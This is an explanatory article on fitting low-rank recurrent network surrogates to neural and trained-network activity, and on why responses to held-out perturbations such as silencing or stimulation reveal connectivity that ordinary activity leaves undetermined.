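# Testing low-rank surrogate models on perturbations they were not fitted to

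## Low-rank surrogates and why they are tested by perturbation

A low-rank surrogate is a simplified recurrent neural network that stands in for a more complicated system, called the reference system. The reference system may be a patch of an animal's cortex or an artificial network trained on a task, and its wiring is usually either unknown or too complex to interpret. Researchers record its activity and adjust the surrogate's connections until the surrogate produces the same activity. The surrogate has so few independent parts that a person can work out which signals it picks up and what it does with them, and researchers hope that the reference system does the same.

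Similar activity is weak evidence for that hope, because circuits with quite different wiring can behave alike when undisturbed. Researchers therefore silence or stimulate some units in the reference system, do the same to the surrogate, and compare the responses. Each such intervention is called a perturbation, and a held-out perturbation is one whose results were not used to fit the surrogate.

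### The rate equation and the meaning of rank

A recurrent network is a set of N units whose outputs feed back to one another. The usual model describes each unit by a smoothly varying firing rate and ignores individual spikes. In the form that Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) use in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, unit i obeys

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) + \sum_{s} I_i^{(s)} u_s(t)$$

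Here x_i is the total input to unit i, and φ(x_i) is its firing rate. The function φ is typically the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent, so the rate levels off when the input is large. The leak term −x_i makes x_i shrink towards zero when nothing else acts on it, with about 37% remaining after a time τ. *Neural timescales from a computational perspective*, a 2024 review by Zeraati, Levina and colleagues, gives a typical τ of 5 to 50 milliseconds for the membrane of a neuron. J_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, so the first sum is the input unit i receives from the rest of the network. The second sum is input from outside the network. Each signal u_s(t), such as the strength of a visual stimulus, reaches unit i with a weight I_i^(s).

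All the wiring sits in the matrix J. A network of 512 units has 262,144 entries in it, and staring at them one by one explains very little. Low rank is a way of having far fewer numbers to look at. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns it has, and in a matrix of rank one every column is a multiple of the same vector. Two lists of N numbers, the connectivity vectors m and n, then fix the whole matrix through J_ij = m_i n_j / N. With three units, m = (1, 2, −1) and n = (3, 0, 1), this gives

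$$J = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\\6&0&2\\-3&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

With this J, the recurrent input to unit i in the rate equation is m_i times a single number, (1/N) Σ n_j φ(x_j), which is the same for every unit. The vector n sets how much each unit's activity contributes to that number, and m sets how strongly each unit receives it. In the example, silencing unit 2 would change nothing in the other two units, because n_2 is zero. Its activity would still look closely involved in what the network is doing, because it receives the strongest recurrent input of the three.

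A matrix of rank R is a sum of R such products, each with its own m and n. A network is low-rank when R is much smaller than N.

Low rank also keeps the activity in a few dimensions. The network's state can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per unit. In the rank-one case, recurrent input can push the point only along m, and a single external input can push it only along its own vector I. Activity in any other direction leaks away without being replenished, which leaves a trajectory in the plane spanned by m and I, however many units the network has. In general, the trajectory stays within R dimensions plus one for each external input, and the R coordinates along the m vectors evolve by a small set of equations of their own, which are the part of the surrogate that people can interpret.

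### Time constants, line attractors and non-normal connectivity

Researchers often use surrogates to study memory, specifically how a circuit holds a signal for seconds when the activity of its individual units decays within milliseconds. Eigenvalues partly explain this. An eigenvector of J is a pattern of activity that J only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. For the rank-one matrix, the pattern is m, and λ is the overlap of the two connectivity vectors, (1/N) Σ m_i n_i. Every other eigenvalue is zero.

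Suppose for simplicity that φ(x) = x. Activity along m then leaks away while the recurrent connections put back a fraction λ of it, and the amount κ of activity along m follows

$$\tau \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -(1-\lambda)\,\kappa$$

This is a decay with time constant τ/(1−λ). If τ is 20 milliseconds, an eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a time constant of 200 milliseconds, and an eigenvalue of 0.99 gives 2 seconds. When λ is complex, the formula uses its real part. At higher rank, the same reasoning applies to each eigenvalue. Beiran and colleagues note that the non-zero eigenvalues equal those of a small R × R matrix of overlaps between the m and n vectors. Zeraati and colleagues caution that in a network with a curved φ, these time constants describe only the neighbourhood of one state.

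At λ = 1 the feedback exactly offsets the leak, and the activity stops decaying. If one eigenvalue equals 1 and the others lie below it, the network has a line attractor. This is a line of states along which activity stays wherever an input has left it, while activity in other directions decays. The standard example is the circuit that holds the eyes still after they have moved. According to *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), brief command pulses move the circuit's activity to a new level, which then persists and keeps the muscle tension steady. The persistence comes from the network, because single neurons in the circuit do not sustain a response to a brief current, and blocking synapses shortens the memory.

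A network can also have a long memory without slow eigenvalues if its connectivity is non-normal, meaning that the eigenvectors of J are not orthogonal. Activity can then grow or linger for a while even though every eigenvalue predicts a fast decay. For example, if one unit excites a second with weight 10 and receives nothing back, both eigenvalues are zero, but a pulse of size 1 in the first unit drives the second up to about 3.7 after one time constant, before both fade. A chain of D units can hold a signal for a time of the order of Dτ by passing it from one unit to the next.

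A line attractor and a feedforward chain can therefore both remember a stimulus, and their recorded activity can look much the same. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024) that fitting a model to a small sample of neurons can make a chain look like a line attractor. Perturbing the activity distinguishes the two, because a shift along a line attractor persists, while the effect of stimulating the last unit of a chain fades after about one τ.

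### Where the approach came from

Several older network models used low-rank matrices before Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2018) gave them a common theory in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*. They studied networks whose connectivity is the sum of a random matrix and a low-rank one, and showed that the geometry of m, n and the input vectors predicts the main features of the activity. The theory can also be used to design networks. To make a network respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B, they set n equal to the input pattern of A and m equal to the weights of the output unit. The response to stimulus A then has a large projection onto n, which produces activity along m and drives the output, while stimulus B produces almost no projection onto n. A rank-two matrix was enough for a harder task, in which a context cue determines which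 of the two stimuli calls for a response.

Those networks were designed by hand. The step towards surrogates was a conjecture in the paper's discussion that, since a low-rank matrix can approximate any matrix, the low-rank part of a trained network's connectivity may determine what the network computes and may help people reverse-engineer it. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) took this up in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* by fitting low-rank networks directly to recorded activity, first from trained networks and then from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Others have since built on the idea, including *JEDI* (2026), which uses low rank to narrow down the many connectivity matrices that could reproduce the same recording.

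It is still unclear how far the conjecture holds. Beiran and colleagues proved that a rank-R network with enough distinct populations of units can approximate any dynamical system in R dimensions, so low rank does not greatly limit what a surrogate can express. Their proof does not show whether real solutions are low-rank. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that a low-rank core generated most of the task activity in trained networks, but that accurate performance and robustness to unfamiliar inputs depended on additional higher-rank connectivity. A surrogate of the core alone could fit the usual activity well and fail when conditions changed.

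### Same activity, different causes

The basic problem arises at any rank. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two brain areas, A and B, are either both active or both silent on each trial. Two circuits could explain this. In the feedforward circuit, an outside input switches A on in half of the trials, and A always switches on B. In the recurrent circuit, each area has its own independent input, which arrives in about 29% of trials, and whichever area becomes active switches on the other. At least one of these inputs arrives in half of the trials, so both circuits produce joint activity in half of the trials and joint silence in the rest. No statistic of A and B can distinguish the circuits, even with infinitely many trials.

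Silencing B distinguishes the two circuits, which no amount of observation could do. A is still active in 50% of trials in the feedforward circuit, but its rate falls to 29% in the recurrent circuit because B no longer helps to activate it.

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches the outputs of its target, from an emulation, which matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. The level matters for low-rank surrogates because they shouldn't be expected to recover individual synapses. Exact synaptic weights are extremely hard to infer even from a recording of every neuron. Qian and colleagues propose a more modest standard for models fitted to neural data, which is to get the slow timescales, unstable directions, oscillations and attractors qualitatively right.

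A model can predict ordinary activity well and still fail on a new stimulus or have the wrong connections. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) showed this in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* with a simulated larval zebrafish whose 36-unit circuit they knew completely. They used a language model to search for the program that best forecast the circuit's activity under three visual stimuli. The best program outperformed established forecasting methods on new data from the same stimuli, but it failed on a fourth stimulus and had the wrong effective connections. A second search, given which connections existed, found their signs and approximate strengths. These models were not low-rank, and a new stimulus is a milder test than direct interference with the units, but the result still counts against ranking surrogates by how well they fit.

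However, a surrogate may pass one kind of perturbation test only because its errors do not affect how it responds to that perturbation. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) constructed two linear rank-one networks with different connectivity but identical activity and output. Adding noise to the input did not distinguish them. Their outputs diverged only when both networks were trained further on the same task.

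### Two tests and two kinds of reference system

Tests of surrogates differ in what data researchers use for fitting. In an unperturbed-only test, they fit the surrogate only to ordinary activity, then perturb it and compare its response with that of the reference system. Sourmpis and colleagues do this, without retraining their models on the perturbed trials. In a new-pattern test, the fitting data include some perturbations, and the surrogate has to predict the responses to others. For example, researchers might fit it to the stimulation of twenty sites and test it on a twenty-first.

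If a surrogate passes the unperturbed-only test, then ordinary activity, together with assumptions such as low rank, was enough to identify the causes that the perturbation depends on. This is the stronger result, and people rely on it when they infer a mechanism from a surrogate fitted to passive recordings. In a new-pattern test, the surrogate is fitted to some perturbation patterns, which provide direct evidence about causes, and tested on others. Passing this test may be all that someone planning the next stimulation experiment needs, but it is only weak evidence that passive recordings would have sufficed. The test is also easier to pass if the new pattern closely resembles the old ones.

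The reference system matters as much as the test. In a trained network, a researcher can read every unit and weight, silence any combination of units, and repeat a trial exactly with and without the perturbation. If the surrogate fails, the researcher can examine the true connectivity to find out why.

Very little of this is possible in a brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured more than 90% of the neurons in any organism's brain at once with single-spike resolution, and in most cortical circuits the recorded neurons are a tiny fraction of the total. Most inputs from outside the circuit are also unrecorded. Perturbations are also less precise. Optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off, often acts on a whole class of cells in an area. When a surrogate of a brain circuit mispredicts the effect of a perturbation, the cause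 may be the surrogate's connectivity, unrecorded neurons, or a wrong assumption about what the light did to the tissue.

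## Fitting a low-rank surrogate to recorded activity

Fitting starts with a low-rank network that has one unit for every recorded unit and random values in its connectivity vectors. An optimiser then changes those values until a simulation of the network reproduces the recorded activity. Valente and colleagues named their version of this procedure LINT, for Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories.

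### Preparing the data

Activity recorded from a trained network needs almost no preparation before fitting. Valente and colleagues simulated 800 trials of a task, stored the activity of every unit, and generated another 800 trials for testing.

Recordings from animals need more preparation before fitting. Valente and colleagues used data from two monkeys that watched a patch of moving, coloured dots. On each trial, a cue told the monkey whether to report the overall direction of motion or the overall colour with an eye movement. Six levels of motion, six levels of colour and two cues made 72 conditions. The data covered 727 neurons in monkey A and 574 in monkey F, all from the frontal eye field, an area of the prefrontal cortex. Valente and colleagues counted each neuron's spikes in 5-millisecond bins, smoothed the counts with a Gaussian window with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds,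 and averaged the correct trials of each condition. They then kept only the 12 dimensions along which the population's activity varied most. Finally, they subtracted each neuron's average time course over all conditions, leaving only the differences between conditions.

Some of these steps limit what the surrogate can predict. The experimenters had not recorded the neurons simultaneously, so the averages don't show which neurons fluctuate together on a single trial. The subtraction matters more for silencing experiments. After the subtraction, zero means that a neuron is firing at its usual rate for that moment of the trial. Setting a unit's output to zero in the surrogate therefore imitates a neuron that always follows its average time course, whereas a neuron silenced by light stops firing.

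### Inputs, loss and optimisation

The surrogate follows the rate equation with a connectivity matrix of rank R. LINT keeps the function φ and the time constant τ fixed and adjusts only the connectivity vectors m and n and the input weights I. A rank-one surrogate with four external inputs has six adjustable parameters per unit, or 3,072 for 512 units. This is just over 1% of the number of entries in an unrestricted connectivity matrix.

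In each round, the optimiser simulates the surrogate with the same external inputs that the reference system received and computes the squared error

$$L = \sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\Big(\phi\big(x_i^{(c)}(t)\big)-\phi\big(\hat{x}_i^{(c)}(t)\big)\Big)^2$$

Here x is the activity of the reference system, x̂ is that of the surrogate, and the sums run over conditions c, units i and time steps t. For the monkeys, Valente and colleagues matched x̂ itself to the processed recordings. A change to m_i alters the activity at every later time step, so the optimiser uses backpropagation through time, which works backwards through the simulation to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the total error. The optimiser then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. For the trained networks, Valente and colleagues made 500 passes through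 the 800 trials.

The loss has no term for task performance, but the fitted surrogates still gave the right answers when connected to the original network's output weights. The activity the surrogates reproduced evidently included the part that drives behaviour.

### Choosing the rank

The researcher has to choose the rank R before fitting. In practice, researchers fit surrogates of rank one, two, three and so on, and stop when a higher rank no longer improves the match on new trials. They usually measure the match with R², the share of the variance in the target activity that the surrogate reproduces. R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate that does no better than the overall mean, and negative for one that does worse.

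Valente and colleagues first tested the method on low-rank networks whose rank they knew. Across four tasks, R² on new trials was between 0.91 and 0.98, although the individual connection weights matched much less well. They then fitted surrogates to full-rank networks. In context-dependent decision-making, a network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and reports whether the cued signal is positive or negative on average. Rank-one surrogates reproduced the activity accurately, and higher ranks helped only marginally. Rank two was enough for delayed match-to-sample, in which a network sees two stimuli separated by a delay and reports whether they were the same. In a third task, whose difficulty could be varied, the network receives a series of inputs, each +1 or −1, and reports the K-th most recent one. For K from 2 to 6, the surrogate needed rank K, so the required rank grew with the number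 of items the network had to remember.

Each of these ranks is the lowest that reproduces ordinary activity, and perturbed activity may need a higher one. In a rank-one surrogate, any perturbation of the other units changes x_i by m_i times a time course that all units share. Stimulating unit 5 and silencing unit 80 must therefore produce the same pattern of indirect responses across the network, differing only in size, sign and timing. If the reference system has a second recurrent mode that is nearly idle in ordinary trials but becomes active when a stimulus pushes the network off its usual path, leaving it out of the surrogate would barely worsen the fit to ordinary recordings.

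The networks in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* have modes of roughly this kind. The task was to stop at an unmarked reward zone on a track, which required tracking distance from a varying speed signal. Changing the speed for a single time step caused an error in the network's estimate of its location, which the full network corrected on the next step. A version with only the two strongest modes did not recover, and it took more than 224 modes to match the full network's correction. The weaker modes mattered much less under familiar conditions, where five modes were enough to collect over 75% of the rewards. However, these results come from truncating the trained matrix, and truncation is a poor guide to the rank a fitted surrogate needs.

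### Why fitting beats truncation

When the connectivity of the reference system is known, a low-rank surrogate can be made without fitting by truncating the connectivity matrix. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of outer products ordered by strength, and truncation keeps only the first R. On the context-dependent task, Valente and colleagues found that truncated networks needed rank four or five to match the activity about as well as a rank-one fit. The truncated networks needed much higher ranks when the original network had begun training with larger random weights, while the fitted surrogates did equally well in both cases.

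Truncation gives the rank-R matrix closest to J entry by entry, regardless of the activity. Suppose J has one mode of strength 3 that reads from directions the activity never enters, and another of strength 1 that reads the stimulus. A rank-one truncation keeps the first mode and deletes the second, which is the only one that affects the activity. A rank-one fit to the activity keeps the second mode, because the first has no effect on the loss. Trained networks can easily end up like this, since they start from random connectivity and training may leave most of it in place.

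Fitting a low-rank model can also compensate for the modes it leaves out. If the weak modes together raise an eigenvalue from 0.90 to 0.99, deleting them makes the network's memory ten times shorter. Truncation alone does not recover the longer memory, but an optimiser can restore it by strengthening the remaining mode.

This flexibility can hurt or help a surrogate in perturbation tests. The strengthened mode replaces several original ones, and the fit guarantees that substitution only for the activity it used. But a surrogate fitted to trials with varied speeds might capture some of the error correction in its few modes, so the failure of the truncated track networks does not prove that every low-rank surrogate would fail in the same way. Settling this would require fitting a surrogate at each rank and then applying the same speed perturbation.

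### Fitting the monkey recordings

Nobody knows the connectivity of the monkeys' frontal eye field, so Valente and colleagues could not truncate it. The inputs were also unknown, so they had to assume them. They gave the surrogate two noisy signals, one for the motion and one for the colour of the dots, plus two context cues. For the first 350 milliseconds, the surrogate received only the context cue, and the loss excluded this period.

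Valente and colleagues fitted 64 of the 72 conditions, chosen at random, and tested on the other 8. A rank-one surrogate reached an R² of 0.66 for monkey A and 0.57 for monkey F, and higher ranks added very little. This is a good result for a network with six numbers per neuron and a single recurrent mode, but it leaves more than a third of the variance unexplained in data already cleaned by averaging, smoothing and the 12-dimension filter. The fit also varied widely between neurons. In monkey A, 14 neurons had an R² below −1, all of which fired rarely. Valente and colleagues acknowledge that purely statistical methods fit the same data better, though they do not identify a dynamical system that could generate the activity.

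The 8 held-out conditions are also a fairly easy test. Each is a new combination of a motion level, a colour level and a cue, and the fitting set contains close neighbours of nearly all of them. The filtering and mean subtraction used all 72 conditions, including these 8. A good score rules out crude overfitting, but it provides little evidence about the surrogate's accuracy in states that no combination of dots and cues would produce.

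The most consequential assumption was that choice-related activity arose from the surrogate's own recurrent connections, since the surrogate received the evidence but no signal about the decision. Valente and colleagues stated this as a hypothesis. Another brain area might instead make the decision and send the result to the frontal eye field. A surrogate with an extra input carrying the choice might fit the same averages but would respond differently to perturbations. A brief perturbation halfway through a trial should have a lasting effect if the decision builds up inside the area, whereas activity should soon return to normal if the decision arrives from elsewhere. Valente and colleagues suggest comparing fits with different input structures, using single trials or simultaneous recordings from several areas.

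In the fitted surrogate, most neurons had small weights and a minority had very large ones. Switching off the small-weight units (570 of 727 for monkey A and 389 of 574 for monkey F) barely changed the surrogate's task performance. This predicts that inactivating the corresponding neurons would barely affect the monkeys' performance, but Valente and colleagues worked from existing recordings and could not test it in the animals.

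*JEDI* shows what happens when a surrogate lacks an input. It uses the same squared-error loss as LINT but lets the connectivity change from trial to trial. A second network, the hypernetwork, converts a short list of numbers for each trial into that trial's m and n vectors. The rate equation has no term for external input. In one test, the reference network had fixed connectivity and received a sine wave at frequencies from 1 to 10 hertz. The fitted connectivity developed eigenvalues whose imaginary parts grew with the frequency of the sine wave, which means the surrogate generated the rhythm itself. *JEDI* counts this as a success because the eigenvalues reflect the oscillations in the data, but it is a problem for predicting perturbations. If a push shifts the timing of the oscillation, the shift should persist in the surrogate, whereas in the reference network the sine wave would tend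 to pull the activity back into step.

### Adding noise to the surrogate

LINT treats every mismatch with the data as error, which is reasonable for averages over many trials. But the same stimulus evokes different activity on each trial, and a deterministic surrogate can account for this variability only through different starting states or through chaotic dynamics that turn tiny differences into large ones.

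Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, put the randomness into the surrogate itself. Let κ_r be the amount of activity along the r-th vector m. Without external inputs, their surrogate follows

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa_r}{dt} = -\kappa_r + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j^{(r)}\,\phi(x_j) + \eta_r(t), \qquad x_j = \sum_{s=1}^{R} m_j^{(s)}\kappa_s$$

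where η_r(t) is random noise that the recurrent connections carry forward in time. A separate observation model describes how the recorded numbers arise from x. For spike counts it is a Poisson distribution, so there is no need to smooth the spikes or average the trials first.

This surrogate is harder to fit because the path of κ is hidden, and the probability of a recording depends on all the paths that could have produced it. Pals and colleagues estimate this probability with variational sequential Monte Carlo, which follows many candidate paths, known as particles. At each time step, the algorithm extends every particle to a new state using both the surrogate's prediction and the recorded data. It then weights each particle by how well it accounts for the data, copies the particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. The product of the average weights from all time steps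 estimates the probability of the recording. Backpropagation then adjusts the surrogate to raise a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability. In tests on simulated data, the fitted surrogate had the wrong amount of noise when the algorithm used too few particles or extended them without using the recorded data.

The rank of a fitted surrogate depends partly on its noise model. Pals and colleagues fitted a stochastic surrogate to one minute of human EEG from 64 scalp electrodes. It needed three dimensions and 3,920 parameters to generate signals as realistic as those from a leading deterministic method, which had needed 16 dimensions and 17,952 parameters. A deterministic fit may therefore model randomness as part of the dynamics. The two models would also respond differently to a small perturbation. If the irregularity comes from chaos, the effect of the perturbation grows until the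 perturbed and unperturbed activity are unrelated. In a noisy system with simple dynamics, the effect can fade in an orderly way, and averaging over trials will reveal it.

The method also works on spikes. A rank-three surrogate fitted to about 850 seconds of spiking in the rat hippocampus generated an oscillation at the same frequency as the tissue's slow electrical rhythm, even though the fit had not used that rhythm. Pals and colleagues also fitted a rank-five surrogate to activity from a monkey reaching towards targets, with the target position as input. They could decode the monkey's hand velocity from the surrogate's estimates of activity with an R² of 0.90.

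To keep this tractable, the model lets noise push the activity only along the m vectors, since otherwise R numbers would not be enough to describe the network's state. Pals and colleagues argue that such shared noise is a sensible stand-in for unobserved inputs, but also call it a pragmatic choice. Real neurons have private noise as well, and some of it will fall in directions outside the span of the m vectors that still affect the network through the n vectors. Those fluctuations act as small natural perturbations, but a surrogate that leaves out this noise cannot learn from them.

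### The relation to linear dynamical systems

Many neuroscientists describe population activity with a simpler model, the latent linear dynamical system. In it, a few hidden variables κ evolve linearly, and each neuron's activity y is a noisy readout of them:

$$\kappa_{t+1} = A\kappa_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C\kappa_t + v_t$$

The closest low-rank network is the linear one, which in discrete time is

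$$y_{t+1} = J y_t + \varepsilon_t$$

with J of rank R. The models look almost interchangeable, but they differ in their treatment of noise. The readout noise v_t affects one measurement and then disappears. In the network, the noise ε_t becomes part of the activity, and the connections pass it on to the next time step.

Valente, Ostojic and Pillow (2021), in *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network models*, worked out when a latent linear dynamical system and a low-rank linear network can replace each other. The network's current activity contains everything that helps to predict its next step (the Markov property). The recorded activity of a latent system generally lacks this property, because each reading is noisy and earlier readings still help to estimate the hidden variables. A low-rank network can copy the relation between neighbouring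 time steps exactly, but it may get the relation across longer delays wrong.

The mismatch vanishes when the readout noise is zero or lies entirely outside the directions in which the hidden variables move the neurons. It also vanishes in a case more relevant in practice, when neurons greatly outnumber hidden variables and each neuron reflects them with random, independent weights. Averaging over neurons then replaces averaging over time. In an example from the paper, a single hidden variable has a variance of about 1.7 and each neuron has readout noise with a variance of 2. Pooling three neurons leaves a noise variance of roughly 0.7, and the network approximation is visibly off. With 100 neurons, the noise variance falls to about 0.02 and the two models agree.

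Conversely, a latent system with R hidden variables can always reproduce a noise-free linear network of rank R. With noise, it may need up to 2R hidden variables and some restrictions on the form of the noise. The hidden variables must then cover the directions the network reads from (the vectors n) as well as those it writes to, because noise along n also enters the recurrent loop.

Latent linear systems have mature fitting methods that handle noise properly from the start, but they do not define the effect of perturbing a neuron. The activity y does not feed back into the hidden variables κ, so perturbing one neuron changes only that neuron's reading. To predict anything more, the researcher has to add an assumption about how stimulation affects κ.

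Converting the latent system into a network supplies such an assumption, though not necessarily a good one. Without readout noise, Valente, Ostojic and Pillow obtain

$$J = CA\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

With one hidden variable, this makes n proportional to m, so each neuron influences the network in proportion to how strongly it reflects the network's state. The three-unit network with m = (1, 2, −1) and n = (3, 0, 1) breaks that rule because its second unit has no influence on the others. The converted model would predict a large effect from silencing that unit. A low-rank network fitted directly can represent such a unit because it has separate vectors for reading and writing.

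### Penalties and priors in newer methods

Many surrogates may fit equally well, even after the researcher has settled the rank, the inputs and the noise. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 add a preference for some of these solutions.

Low rank is itself a preference of this kind. *JEDI* compares rank-five surrogates with unrestricted ones on a simulated reference network that also had rank five. Both reproduced the activity well, but the unrestricted surrogates did much worse when *JEDI* used what the model had learned from one task to predict activity in a related one, such as a cosine input after a sine. The comparison somewhat favours low rank, since *JEDI* set the surrogates' rank to the known true rank.

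*A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that splits the latent variables into groups and discourages statistical dependence between them. In a test on 20 simulated units driven by two independent three-dimensional systems, every method compared, including LINT, reproduced the activity with an R² of about 0.85. However, the remaining dependence between the two groups was about 0.13 with the penalty and 0.86 in an ordinary low-rank network, against a true value of about 0.1. Such a difference can affect predicted responses to perturbations only if it reflects a change in J. A penalty that acts during training can change J, but merely choosing new coordinates for the latent variables does not.

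Arora and Pillow (2025), in *Efficient Training of Minimal and Maximal Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks*, first consider the case where the target dynamics are known. The recurrent term in the equation for κ_r is a weighted sum of the curves φ(x_j), with the entries of n as the weights. If m is random and fixed, n can be found by ordinary regression, without backpropagation through time. They extend this view to networks with infinitely many units, which amount to a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible dynamics. They also describe how to speed up training by choosing the most informative activity patterns. A prior over dynamics is particularly relevant to perturbations because it determines how the surrogate behaves in states that the data never reached.

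The simplest preference, a small penalty on the squared size of the weights, can have the same kind of influence. If ordinary activity never varies along some direction, the values of n in that direction have no effect on the loss. The penalty shrinks these values to zero, but without it they depend largely on their random starting values. The two surrogates reproduce the recordings equally well, but stimulation along that direction produces an arbitrary network response in the unpenalised surrogate and none in the penalised one.

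## What unperturbed activity leaves undetermined

A surrogate can mispredict a perturbation even if it perfectly reproduces an arbitrarily long recording of every unit with no measurement error. Unperturbed activity varies in only a few directions, so the recording contains no information about how the network would respond to activity in the others.

### The free part of n

The gap is easiest to see in a linear network of rank one, where φ(x) = x, with a single input vector I. If the network starts at rest, its activity stays in the plane of m and I and has the form x(t) = κ(t)m + v(t)I, where v is a smoothed copy of the input signal. Putting this into the rate equation gives

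$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \frac{n\cdot m}{N}\,\kappa + \frac{n\cdot I}{N}\,v$$

where n·m is short for Σ n_i m_i. The N entries of n affect the activity only through two numbers, the overlap of n with m and its overlap with I.

The vector n is the sum of a part n_∥ that lies in the plane and a part n_⊥ perpendicular to it. Both overlaps of n_⊥ are zero, so replacing it with any other vector perpendicular to the plane leaves every unit's activity unchanged at every moment. In a network of rank R with N_in inputs, the data fix R + N_in numbers for each n vector, provided the activity varies in all those directions. The rank-one surrogate that Valente and colleagues fitted to monkey A had 727 units and four inputs. If its transfer function were linear, the recordings would fix five numbers in n and leave 722 free.

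A stimulating current enters along a direction s of its own, which has one entry per unit. If w is the smoothed time course of the current and λ = n·m/N is the eigenvalue, the equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -(1-\lambda)\,\kappa + \frac{n\cdot I}{N}\,v + \frac{n\cdot s}{N}\,w$$

The overlap n·s includes n_⊥·s, which ordinary activity does not constrain. A steady current of size 1 shifts κ by (n·s/N)/(1−λ), so the recurrent loop multiplies any error in the overlap by 1/(1−λ). This factor is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 100 when λ is 0.99. The error is therefore amplified most in surrogates of circuits with long memories, where λ is close to 1.

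Stimulation in an experiment will rarely lie in the plane. Averaged over 727 units, less than 1% of the squared length of a single-unit direction falls within a five-dimensional span. A current into unit i alone has n·s = n_i, but a stimulus s may also have no overlap with n. Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, point out that recurrent activity along m can arise only if n overlaps the input vector or m itself. A current with no such overlap changes only the units it enters.

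### Two networks with the same ordinary activity

Three units are enough to show the problem. Let J_ij = m_i n_j, without the factor 1/N to keep the numbers round, and m = (1, 0, 0). The input vector is (0, 1, 0), and the input is constant at 1. Network A has n = (0.5, 1, 0) and network B has n = (0.5, 1, 2).

Unit 2 receives the input and settles at 1. Unit 1 receives half of its own activity plus all of unit 2's, so it settles at 2, the solution of x_1 = 0.5x_1 + 1. Unit 3 receives nothing and stays at 0, so n_3 has no effect. Both networks follow the same path to the state (2, 1, 0). That final state alone would show only that 2n_1 + n_2 = 2, but unit 1 rises later than unit 2, and the shape of the rise determines n_1 and n_2 separately.

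| Condition | Output of network A | Output of network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input only | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Additional input of 1 to unit 3 | (2, 1, 1) | (6, 1, 1) |
| Unit 2 silenced | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Driving unit 3 triples the activity of unit 1 in B but has no indirect effect in A. If B were the reference system and A the surrogate, A would fit B's unperturbed activity perfectly, but its prediction for this perturbation would be badly wrong.

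Silencing unit 2 is a drastic intervention, but it cannot distinguish the networks because it removes the signal that starts the recurrent activity in both. A would get a perfect score on this test as a surrogate of B. Silencing either of the other units cannot distinguish them either, because unit 3 is already silent and silencing unit 1 breaks its feedback onto itself, which is equally strong in both networks.

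Silencing a unit can be informative when n_⊥ has weight on active units. For example, two networks could share m = (1, 1, 0) and the input vector (0, 0, 1), but have n = (0.25, 0.25, 1) and n = (1.25, −0.75, 1) respectively. Units 1 and 2 always have equal activity, so the differences between the n vectors cancel, and both networks settle at (2, 2, 1). When unit 1 is silenced, they no longer cancel, and unit 2 settles at 1.33 in the first network and 0.57 in the second.

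### Curved transfer functions

Most surrogates use the hyperbolic tangent, which weakens the argument but does not overturn it. The inputs x still lie in the span of m and the input vectors, but n is applied to the firing rates φ(x), and applying the hyperbolic tangent to each coordinate separately takes the rates out of that span. Consider two units with m = (1, 2), n_⊥ = (2, −1) and no external input. At κ = 1 the inputs are (1, 2), and in a linear network their dot product with n_⊥ would be 2×1 − 1×2 = 0. With the hyperbolic tangent, the rates are (0.76, 0.96), and their dot product with n_⊥ is 0.56. *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* (Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that the orthogonal part can therefore affect the dynamics of a nonlinear network, and that ordinary activity carries some information about it.

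The amount of information the activity provides depends on how far it bends. At κ = 0.1, the same n_⊥ gives a reading of only 0.002, which measurement noise would easily hide.

Unperturbed activity leaves part of n undetermined, however strong the activity is. If two units have the same entry in every m vector and every input vector, they receive the same input at every moment and fire identically. Only the sum of their n entries affects the network, so recordings of unperturbed activity can't determine the individual entries. Stimulating just one of the two units would determine them. Kim and colleagues derive the equivalent result for very large networks with randomly drawn weights, where the dynamics depend only on the average n among units with given values of m and the input weights. Unperturbed activity therefore doesn't determine how individual n entries vary around that average.

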